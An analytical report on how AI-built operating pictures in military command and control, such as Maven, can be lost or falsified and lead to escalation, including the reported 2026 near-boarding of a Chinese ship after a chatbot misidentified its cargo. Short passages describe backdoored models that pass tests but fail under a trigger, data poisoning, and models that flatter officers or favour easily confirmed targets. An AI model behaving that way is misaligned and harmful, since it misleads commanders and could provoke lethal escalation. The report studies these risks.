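# How Reliance on AI in Military Command and Control Can Cause Misperception and Unintended Escalation When Situational Awareness Is Lost

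## Command and control, situational awareness and escalation

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems that a military uses to assess a situation, make decisions and direct its forces. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for a growing share of this work, especially to combine reports from satellites, radars, drones and intercepted communications into one view of events. This lets commanders act faster, but they come to depend on a view that they did not assemble and often cannot check. If that view is false or missing in a crisis, they could respond to an attack that never happened. A 2026 study by RAND, an American research organisation, for the British Foreign Office found some research on the individual trends changing C2 but little on how they interact.

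A small example shows what C2 involves. Suppose a destroyer is patrolling a narrow strait while two governments are trading threats. Its radar picks up an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, closing at 480 knots. The captain has five minutes before the aircraft is overhead, and less before it could release a weapon. The aircraft does not answer the radio. It could be an airliner on the wrong frequency, a patrol plane sent to take photographs, or an attacker. Operators track the contact and compare it with civil flight schedules. A second ship sends its own radar track over a data link. An officer reads out the rules of engagement, which set out when the ship may fire. The captain asks headquarters for guidance if there is time, decides, and gives an order that the crew carries out. A regional headquarters goes through the same cycle with hundreds of contacts at once.

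### Three levels of knowing

In those five minutes, the captain needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. This three-part definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. On the destroyer, perceiving means detecting an aircraft at a certain height, speed and bearing. Understanding means working out that it is, say, a fighter flying an attack profile. Projecting means judging that it will be within missile range in two minutes. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee that Endsley chaired, describes how researchers use these three levels to work out what people need to know in a given job, in fields that include command and control.

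AI systems now supply much of the first level of situational awareness, perception. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses, describes image-recognition models that pick out tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, and other models that sift radar, audio, phone calls and social-media posts. AI also supplies a good part of the second level, comprehension. Data-fusion software combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate, which feeds the operating picture, the display or report that commanders use to follow the situation. Vendors offer language models that write the accompanying briefing. AI's contribution to the third level, projection, is more uneven. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a Pentagon planning programme meant to play out courses of action automatically, which is a kind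 of projection. Forecasting what a frightened government will do is harder than finding a tank in a photograph, and there are far fewer past cases to learn from.

Each level builds on the one before, so an early error affects the later ones. If software labels the airliner a fighter, the captain may then reason soundly from a false premise. An officer who receives the label, the interpretation and the forecast together has less basis for doubting them than one who has watched the raw radar return and might sense that something is wrong.

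### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system uses AI to turn data into assessments or recommendations for a human who decides. Wood and colleagues trace decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that programmers wrote by hand. Newer systems learn their patterns from data. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it.

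*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, illustrates how a decision support system would work. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and local social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target looks ready to move, the system recalculates using only the aircraft already overhead, and warns that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the choice. The system does not fire any weapons, but it determines which targets and options they consider.

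That division of labour puts decision-support systems outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this as a gap, which rests on a presumption that a human exercises judgement simply by authorising force. The distinction also matters for escalation, because a failure in decision support may lead a person to choose to fire for reasons that are false, whereas a malfunctioning autonomous weapon may fire without anyone choosing to.

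Drinkall further divides the category into software that improves awareness of the battlefield and software that proposes actions. The first kind matters most here because the problem starts with a wrong picture of the battlefield. But software that proposes actions also depends on such a picture, and if the picture is wrong, the proposals will be flawed.

### Misperception

A misperception is a mistaken belief about an event or about another side's actions, capabilities or intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose treatment of the subject is standard, used the word broadly in *War and Misperception* (1988) to include wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react to one's own policy.

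Twenty years earlier, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) had argued that decision-makers fit incoming information to the theories and images they already hold. The effect is stronger when the data are more ambiguous and when decision-makers are more confident in the theory. For a captain facing an unidentified contact, this is the mechanism that matters most. Part of the evidence came from a laboratory experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people a series of playing cards, some with suit and colour reversed, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and at first often mistook them for normal ones. Once a guess had received a little confirmation, people tended to keep it.

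Jervis argued that even disciplined people fit new evidence to their existing beliefs, because facts need interpretation and someone who revised every belief at each stray report would never hold a steady view of anything. Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted each new Nazi move to his existing opinion just as Chamberlain did. Still, Jervis thought decision-makers err more often by clinging to a view than by dropping it too soon. He also argued that evidence about another state's intentions is usually ambiguous, like the image of a ball seen with one eye. A golf ball close by, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can cast exactly the same image on the retina, so a wrong guess about which ball it is would not be a distortion.

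After a week of threats, the destroyer's captain already suspects that an attack is coming. A silent aircraft closing fast fits that suspicion, and so would a failed data link if the captain expects an attack to start with jamming.

Another point in Jervis's later article applies to software failures, though the article predates the software by decades. A state can misread a rival's motives or the situation the rival faces. When the rival does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they had misread its motives. If a rival's forces scatter as a precaution because its own operating picture has collapsed, observers will therefore be inclined to attribute the move to its intentions rather than its situation.

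### Three kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Participants can disagree about which thresholds are significant. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence site because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation.

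The RAND study classified escalation by how it comes about. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain or to avoid losing. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy.

Accidental escalation comes from an act that the leadership did not intend, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised launch. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

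Inadvertent escalation falls between deliberate and accidental escalation. One side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. Washington had considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China's entry brought two more years of war. Historians long believed that the threshold for Chinese intervention was the approach to the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, but later research in Chinese records places it at the 38th parallel, far to the south. A commander at the time could hardly have been sure where the threshold was, since historians with access to archives needed decades to locate it.

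The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea of inadvertent escalation for the nuclear age. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that the pressures of a large conventional war could push leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted. In his European scenario, NATO aircraft would attack Soviet air-defence radars and NATO navies would hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic, all for sound conventional reasons. Moscow would see both its early warning and its surviving means of retaliation shrink, and might use nuclear weapons before it lost them. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) argued more generally that such pressure naturally accompanies conventional fighting between nuclear-armed states, and requires neither an accident nor a preference for nuclear war.

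Posen named three causes of inadvertent escalation, and Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, argues that AI could aggravate all of them. The first is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The second is offensive military doctrine. The third is the "fog of war", the confusion that surrounds the gathering, analysis and passing on of information in a conflict, which includes the loss of an operating picture. Johnson's argument is theoretical, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure how often it would operate.

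Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not know it is about to cross a line and needs to learn where the line is. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and trained crews. These remedies can also conflict. Morgan and colleagues warn that measures to deter an enemy may make a dangerous accident more likely.

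A leader's action based on a false picture does not fit neatly into the category of deliberate, inadvertent or accidental escalation. Say the captain fires on the aircraft because the display shows an attack under way. The shot is deliberate, but it resembles inadvertent escalation because the captain sees it as self-defence while the other government sees an unprovoked first blow. It also rests on a machine error, and the RAND study notes that escalating on a false report resembles accidental escalation in some ways. Johnson makes much the same point about nuclear use that follows a false alarm. This mixed case is the most relevant to AI in command and control, and remedies for a single kind of escalation will not cover it.

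### The causal chain

Put together, these ideas give a sequence by which AI in C2 could lead to a conflict that neither side wanted:

1. A military relies on AI for its operating picture, until its commanders have no other view as quick or as complete.
2. In a crisis they lose the picture. The loss may be noticed, as with a blank screen or a dead link, or unnoticed, when the display looks normal but is false, stale or incomplete.
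3. Leaders cannot tell what caused the failure: a fault, an attack, or an attack by some third party. Establishing who, if anyone, caused an incident is called attribution.
4. They misread the other side, and take the failure or its effects for a hostile move.
5. They act on that belief, and the act escalates the conflict.

Commanders who lose situational awareness without noticing will not ask why their picture of events is wrong, so they pass from the second link to the fourth without the doubt that might have slowed them down.

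RAND's 2026 study generally supports several of the links. It found that new C2 technology creates dependence on data, that reliance on commercial satellites, cloud services and cables complicates attribution, and that a state unsure whether its C2 would survive an attack may have reason to strike first. It concluded that current trends are, on balance, potentially destabilising, but it also found that resilient, distributed C2 can strengthen deterrence. Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* that the vulnerability of American, Chinese and Russian command systems raises the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, for example if cyber-espionage is misread.

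The chain can break at any link. A lookout on the destroyer may see an airliner's tail through binoculars. A technician may trace the dead link to a blown fuse within a minute. The captain may suspect an attack and still wait, or fire a warning flare, and the other government may accept an apology. Escalation requires every link to hold, so the probabilities multiply. With invented numbers, if each of the four steps after the first followed one time in ten, one initial failure in 10,000 would lead to the last step. If each followed half the time, one in sixteen would. A tense crisis pushes the odds toward the second figure because it both shortens the time for checking and strengthens the expectation of attack. An average taken from quiet years would therefore understate the risk during a crisis.

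History gives reason to doubt the last link in particular. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* holds that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is stronger evidence against stray shots growing into wars by themselves than against the chain above, in which a leader may well authorise the decisive act because of a mistaken belief. Jervis, who studied such beliefs for much of his career, thought that no definitive conclusion about their effect on war was possible, because wars also begin between states that see each other accurately and no one can rerun a crisis with the error corrected.

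## How AI builds the commander's picture and how that picture is lost

A symbol on a commander's map is the result of many steps. A sensor records something, a communications link transmits the recording, and computers prepare it for a model that detects and classifies the objects in it. Fusion software combines the result with other reports, a language model may write it up, and a display presents it. Every stage discards information because no headquarters could work from the raw data. How far a commander can trust the symbol depends on what information was discarded and whether anyone can still find out what it was.

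### From the sensor to the map

Suppose the headquarters directing the destroyer in the strait also has a drone over the coast. The drone films a long truck under netting at the edge of a village. The truck may be carrying anti-ship missiles or drainpipes.

Some information is missing before any software runs. The camera covers one stretch of ground, from one angle, and only while the drone is overhead. If the truck pulled in an hour earlier and a plumber got out, there is no record of it. The next bay along the coast looks empty on the map, either because nothing is there or because no sensor has covered it.

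Video needs more capacity than a crowded or jammed radio link can offer, so the drone compresses it before sending. Compression preserves large shapes but drops fine detail, which here might be the seam of a hatch or the gap between two pipes. A weak link also loses some frames and delays others. An analyst at headquarters cannot tell from the image alone whether a blurred edge is a feature of the truck or was caused by the transmission.

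At the receiving end, software samples the video, cuts the frames into tiles and shrinks them to the size the model accepts. When more video arrives than the computers can handle, some feeds wait. Shortages of computing power are most likely near the front. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council report, notes that military AI often has to run offline there, within strict limits on size, weight and power. The commander sees results only from the feeds the computers have processed, and may have no list of those still waiting.

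A detection model then gives each object a label and a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.71". It can use only the labels it learned in training, so it either labels an unfamiliar kind of truck as the nearest match or misses it. Operators set a threshold, and objects that score below it do not appear on the map. Raising the threshold keeps more trucks mislabeled as launchers off the map, but it also hides more real launchers.

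The rarity of real launchers makes this worse. In a hypothetical region with 100,000 trucks, ten of them launchers, a model might find nine of the ten and mislabel one ordinary truck in a thousand as a launcher. The map would then show about 109 launchers, of which about 100 would be ordinary trucks. The model's score cannot establish which ones are real, because it measures how closely an image matches a learned pattern. It equals the chance of being right only if someone has calibrated the model on similar scenes.

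Before fusion software can combine two reports, it must determine whether they concern the same object. Suppose one sensor has identified a truck as a "possible launcher" and another picks up a military radio call from within two kilometres of it. If the software links the two reports, it may change the label to "active launcher". If the link is wrong, the software has combined a real truck and an unrelated radio into a launcher that does not exist. It can also make the opposite mistake and count one launcher seen by two sensors as two. In either case, the map shows a single position and identity for each entry and leaves out any disagreement between the sources unless the designers chose to keep it.

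Fusion software also fills gaps in sensor data. When a radar loses an aircraft, tracking software commonly keeps moving its symbol along the last known course for a while. At 480 knots, the symbol moves eight nautical miles in a minute. If the aircraft turned back at the same speed when the radar lost it, it would by then be sixteen nautical miles from its symbol.

A language model may then summarize the entries in a paragraph for the morning briefing. Hedges are the easiest words to cut, so "vehicle consistent with a launcher, moderate confidence, single source" can become "a launcher near the village". The model may also add a connection that no source made, such as that the launcher moved there in response to yesterday's naval patrol, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the true ones around it.

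The display shows all this as a red symbol. Information lost at the sensor or on the link is gone permanently, but most of what is lost later can be recovered because the original data is often still in an archive. An officer who suspects a problem can often click through to the original video, but checking it takes a few minutes, and few people have that much time at the pace of recent operations.

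### Maven and its language models

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines most of these stages in one product. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to find objects in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The number has since risen considerably. Vision models draw a yellow box round each suspected target in live video. On the same screen, users can confirm the label, compare weapons within reach of the target by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

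Before the Maven Smart System, commanders consulted eight or nine systems to build their picture, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Some analysts carried printouts between terminals. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS extrapolates from Palantir's growth claims that it had roughly 80,000 a year later. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was using it by March 2026. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, having already replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Marine units therefore report events through the same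 system their commanders use to read about them, so one fault can affect both the reporting and the reading.

The best public figures for tempo come from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Terrill gives an official figure of more than 2,000 within 96 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) uses a different baseline and puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion.

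These numbers measure output. The latest public accuracy figures date from 2024, when evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Image recognition has improved since then, and Kane and Chaudhry accept that the gap may have closed or reversed. They complain that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were right. They also cite a stated goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time.

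Language models came to Maven late. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. CSIS lists tools that let users question documents, build assistants and create new functions without writing code. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude was an add-on, a convenient interface to data fusion and damage assessment modules that are older than any language model. If that is right, losing the language model would remove Maven's summaries but leave its map. Staff would still notice the loss, since an anonymous official cited by CSIS credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

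The model in Maven has already changed. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the coming switch, and by late September OpenAI had replaced Anthropic, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). A new model will probably leave out different caveats and make different mistakes, so officers who had learned where the old one tended to go wrong have to learn the new one's weaknesses.

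### NATO's version and Russia's Svod

NATO finalised its own contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025, DefenseScoop reported. NATO's version of Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It accepts AI models from different suppliers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. It monitors forces on the eastern flank, detects Russian movements, looks for gaps in the defences and recommends which units to move.

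Louis Mosley, head of Palantir's British arm, told *The Times* that in a war with Russia the whole process of building the common operating picture would depend on Palantir's system. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish report on the interview, adds that France and Germany have long been wary of depending on the company for essential command systems. Mosley has a commercial interest in the claim, which describes a plan for a war that has not happened. But if 32 countries use the same map, a mistake on it reaches all of them, so an ally's agreement is no longer much of a check.

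Russia has moved towards smaller tools. Svod, a "tactical situational awareness complex" that Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced in August 2025, combines reports from satellites, aerial reconnaissance and other intelligence to help front-line commanders make decisions. Trials in field units were due that autumn, with large-scale production to follow. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* says it is unclear whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of older projects. One of those projects reached production by 2018 but then suffered from unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming. In late January 2026 UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, still described Russia as preparing to deploy Svod, and there is little public evidence that it works at scale.

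A simpler Russian system, Glaz/Groza, is more widely used. A drone operator puts a crosshair on an object and clicks once. Glaz extracts the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates the range and elevation for the guns. This cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Russian specialists rate their AI for images and signals as close to or ready for field use, and their AI for text as barely past basic research. For now, a false Russian picture is therefore more likely to come from a mislabelled image than from a badly written summary. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, warns that networked systems of this kind are vulnerable to spoofing, intrusion and data manipulation.

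### Why reliance grows

The simplest reason to use AI is the volume of data. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, said in a speech, "We're drowning with data." In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of the company's imagery. Maven handles about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day.

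AI can also reduce the number of staff needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely seen as the most efficient in American history. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison may overstate how much labor Maven saves. But even a much smaller reduction would matter if Maven failed, because the remaining staff could not do by hand what 2,000 people once did.

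The alternatives to Maven are disappearing. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying in September 2026 that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. People copied detections between those systems by hand, which was slow and must have introduced errors. But an officer who saw a launcher on one screen and nothing on the next had a reason to ask why. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, the official in charge of Maven training says the system is reaching units so fast that instruction has to hurry to keep up. The planned course for operators lasts eight hours, which leaves little time to practise working without Maven.

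US policy also favors rapid adoption of AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. The memorandum calls for an "AI-first" force and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It starts seven priority projects, one of which, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the strike. Vendors must be able to get their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement, and the list of "blockers" includes testing and evaluation.

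Two less prominent provisions may matter more for reliance. Officials are to use data on usage and mission impact to decide which AI systems to fund, which rewards units for using them. Exercises that do not meaningfully include AI or autonomous systems also face a review of their funding. Exercises in which the AI fails halfway through would presumably pass this review, but those in which a staff practices running a battle with radios and paper maps, a skill it needs after an outage, might not.

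There is a reasonable case for the strategy. Newer models are usually better, so a force that waits two years for certification may keep making mistakes that a current model would avoid. The memorandum also requires modular designs, which make a failed component easier to replace. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved to be removed, but they object that nobody built the capacity to test the systems that were then let in. The Pentagon's operational testing office lost about half its staff in May 2025. A year later, the number of AI companies with access to the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme and promised that the change would bring rigorous testing. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop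 that Maven has spread simply because people like it.

### Four kinds of loss

An outage removes all or part of the commander's picture. A power cut, a severed cable, a faulty update or an attack on a data centre can cause one, and so can a government's own decision. In 2024 Russia banned Discord, a chat platform for gamers that its own drone units were using to stream video and coordinate attacks. The ban abruptly disrupted the units' video and coordination networks.

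Gradual degradation happens when sources stop reporting one by one, data age, or conditions change from those in the model's training data. The map stays full, but fewer and fewer of its symbols are based on recent observations. Kunertova notes that military models are trained mostly on synthetic data or data from earlier wars, which may fit the present war badly. A new camouflage pattern can lower the detection rate without triggering any alarm. Records can also be out of date, as one apparently was for the school in Minab, Iran, that American forces struck on the first day of the war.

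Adversaries use deception to make the commander's picture wrong. Armies have used dummy tanks and false radio traffic for generations, and AI gives them more targets. An opponent might mislead the sensors, corrupt the data a model learns from or tamper with the model itself, though experts at an Atlantic Council workshop considered people an easier target than any of these. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a tampered model could behave normally in every test and fail only under a particular condition. Users may not notice tampering either. In early 2025, a doctored copy of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that Russian troops used as a battlefield map, secretly sent their locations and files to someone else. Feeding false information into the app would be harder than stealing data from it, but soldiers might be no more likely to notice.

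The system can also make errors without an adversary. It may mislabel a truck, merge two vehicles or generate a sentence that no source supports. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe subtler faults, such as a model giving officers the answers they want, or learning to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. Researchers have produced faults of these types in experiments with leading models, but it is not publicly known whether they occur in Maven or Svod.

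| Kind of loss | What the user sees | Whether anyone notices | How staff might discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A blank screen, an error message or a map that has stopped updating | Usually at once, though one dead feed can pass for a quiet period | Connection alarms, test messages, a call to the unit that sends the data |
| Gradual degradation | A normal map with fewer fresh reports behind it | Often late, because no single moment marks the change | The age of each report, a fall in the usual number of detections, checks against objects in known positions |
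| Deception by an adversary | A normal map with false objects on it or real ones missing | Seldom, because the adversary wants it to look plausible | A different type of sensor, a person on the spot, contradictions between sources |
| Error generated by the system | A normal map or fluent summary with a wrong label, link or claim | Seldom, unless the mistake is absurd | The original image or intercept, a second analyst, regular tests with known answers |

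Real cases will often fit more than one row. Jamming may cut off one feed and only reduce the data from another, and tracking software that fills the gaps with guesses adds errors of its own. Kunertova finds that as these systems grow more complex, it becomes harder to tell interference from an ordinary failure.

### One report counted three times

A commander's picture can be wrong even when no sensor is faulty and no sentence is false. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* gives a hypothetical example in which a military exercise includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The label "exercise" gets lost along the way. The officer receives three products that agree with each other but all come from the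 same invented event.

The same can happen with a real but doubtful report. Suppose headquarters puts the chance that the coastal battery is about to attack the destroyer at 10%, and then receives a report that the launcher is preparing to fire. Such a report might appear, say, 80% of the time if the threat is real and 20% of the time if it is not, making it four times as likely when the threat is real.

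Picture 1,000 situations like this one. The threat is real in 100 of them, and the report appears in 80. It is absent in 900, and the report appears in 180 of those anyway. Of the 260 situations with a report, 80 are real, which is 31%. In terms of odds, the calculation multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%.

Now let three AI tools each summarise the report, and let the staff treat the summaries as three independent sources. They multiply by four three times:

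1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, which is a probability of 64/73, or 88%.

If the reports came from three separate sensors, the correct probability would be 88%, because all three would rarely be wrong together. This is why data fusion is useful. But three summaries of one report are all wrong whenever that report is wrong. They appear in the same 260 situations as the single report, so the correct probability is still 31%. By counting the summaries as separate reports, the staff have gone from "probably not" to "almost certainly" with no new information. The effect is also large when the threat seems remote. From a starting probability of 1%, one report justifies 4%, and counting it three times gives 39%.

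If each tool analyzed the original video, the summaries could be slightly stronger evidence than a single report, because a second analysis may catch a mistake in the first. But repeated analysis cannot expose a decoy that looks real in the video.

Engineers who build tracking networks sometimes call this problem data incest. They tag each measurement with its origin, or use formulas that remain safe when sources overlap by an unknown amount. Those methods suit numbers such as position and speed, but a paragraph that one language model wrote from another's has no tag unless the designers add one. *A Simulated War* recommends that each report stay labeled with its origin through every summary, export and exchange between allies.

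### A false picture and a blank screen

A commander whose screen goes blank knows something is wrong. The staff can radio the ship, send an aircraft to look, or wait, and they still have their earlier estimate, 10% in this example. A commander with three summaries that agree puts the probability at 88% and sees no reason to check. If headquarters would authorise a strike at 80%, the false picture leads to a strike where a blank screen would have caused a delay.

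The false picture can also spread before anyone doubts it. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes a live, synchronised view that all users share. An officer who calls a neighbouring headquarters for a second opinion may hear the same error repeated and take it for confirmation. Meanwhile, ships move on orders based on the false picture, and the other side reacts. Those reactions are real, unlike the original error, and they enter the picture as new evidence of hostility.

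These are inferences about how people are likely to behave, and their strength depends on how readily people accept a machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias. A sceptical officer with enough time might notice within minutes that the picture is false.

Losing the whole picture is sometimes worse than having one with errors. A map that gets one truck wrong still shows the other vehicles correctly, but an outage during a real attack may leave air defences without the warning they need. Reliance on AI makes an outage more damaging, because a small staff that no longer has its older systems has little to fall back on.

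The risk of escalation also depends on whether the picture is false or missing, and on what a false picture shows. If the map shows a launcher that isn't there, the commander may order a strike. If it wrongly shows a quiet coast, the destroyer may be exposed to a surprise attack, but headquarters has no reason to fire first and will probably leave the missile crews alone. If the map goes dark during a crisis, officers may take the outage for the start of an attack and put the crews on alert or even fire first.

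## False and outdated information in the 2026 war with Iran

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Shortly before they would have acted, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September. If its sources are right, false information that looked normal nearly led to action against a nuclear-armed state.

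Two other incidents in the war involved mistaken information: an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and the loss of three American jets to Kuwaiti fire. AI's role in them is much less clear.

### The Chinese ship

The error began with intelligence about a ship's cargo manifest, which an analyst at Special Operations Command had received from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a detailed retelling of CNN's story, the analyst entered the intelligence into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases, and concluded that the cargo consisted of nuclear weapons components.

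It is not publicly known how the chatbot reached that conclusion. Manifests describe goods in a few words, and many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium, have both civilian and nuclear uses. The chatbot may have read too much into an ambiguous entry, connected the ship to the wrong company, or invented a link that was in none of the sources. Rechecking the manifest might immediately expose an invented link, but an ambiguous entry could mislead a human reader too.

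The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders were therefore relying on AI without knowing it, so an officer who distrusted chatbots would have had no reason to apply that distrust to the report.

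CNN's four sources agreed that the military had begun planning to intercept the ship. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that military aircraft were in the air. Only one source reported both details. Ynetnews attributes both to all four sources, which overstates the evidence.

Officials called off the boarding before anything happened at sea, and the ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

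Neither Schuler nor Ynetnews explains why officials rechecked the report when they did. They may have been following a rule that requires staff to review the underlying intelligence before Americans board a foreign ship, in which case a safeguard worked, though late. It is also possible that the outcome depended on who was on duty, because one officer happened to feel uneasy.

### What the evidence supports

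The account of the ship rests entirely on anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* also notes that the type of chatbot is unknown. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so knowing which type the analyst used might reveal less about the risk than one would expect.

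The two most quoted judgements, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from a single source. The government could check the first against the ship's cargo, but the second is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding might have ended with an apology to a cooperative crew, or with someone being shot.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Militaries often decline to discuss intelligence whether or not a story is true, so the lack of response is neither a confirmation nor a denial.

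The basic story is fairly credible because four sources describe the same sequence of events. But they may not be fully independent, since all four could have learned of the incident from one internal review. The many articles that followed add little evidence because they retell CNN's story. Counting them as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of the staff who count three summaries of one report as three reports.

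### The senators' letter

Within days, three senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ask for an investigation. They were Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee. Targeted News Service carried Reed's press release about the letter on 21 September.

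The senators wanted inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, to have unrestricted access to information about the aborted interception and the Minab strike. They also asked the watchdogs to find out whether other serious failures had been kept secret. Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* quotes them as writing that no intelligence product should go out with AI-generated errors, particularly one that could prompt "a kinetic action against a nuclear-armed adversary".

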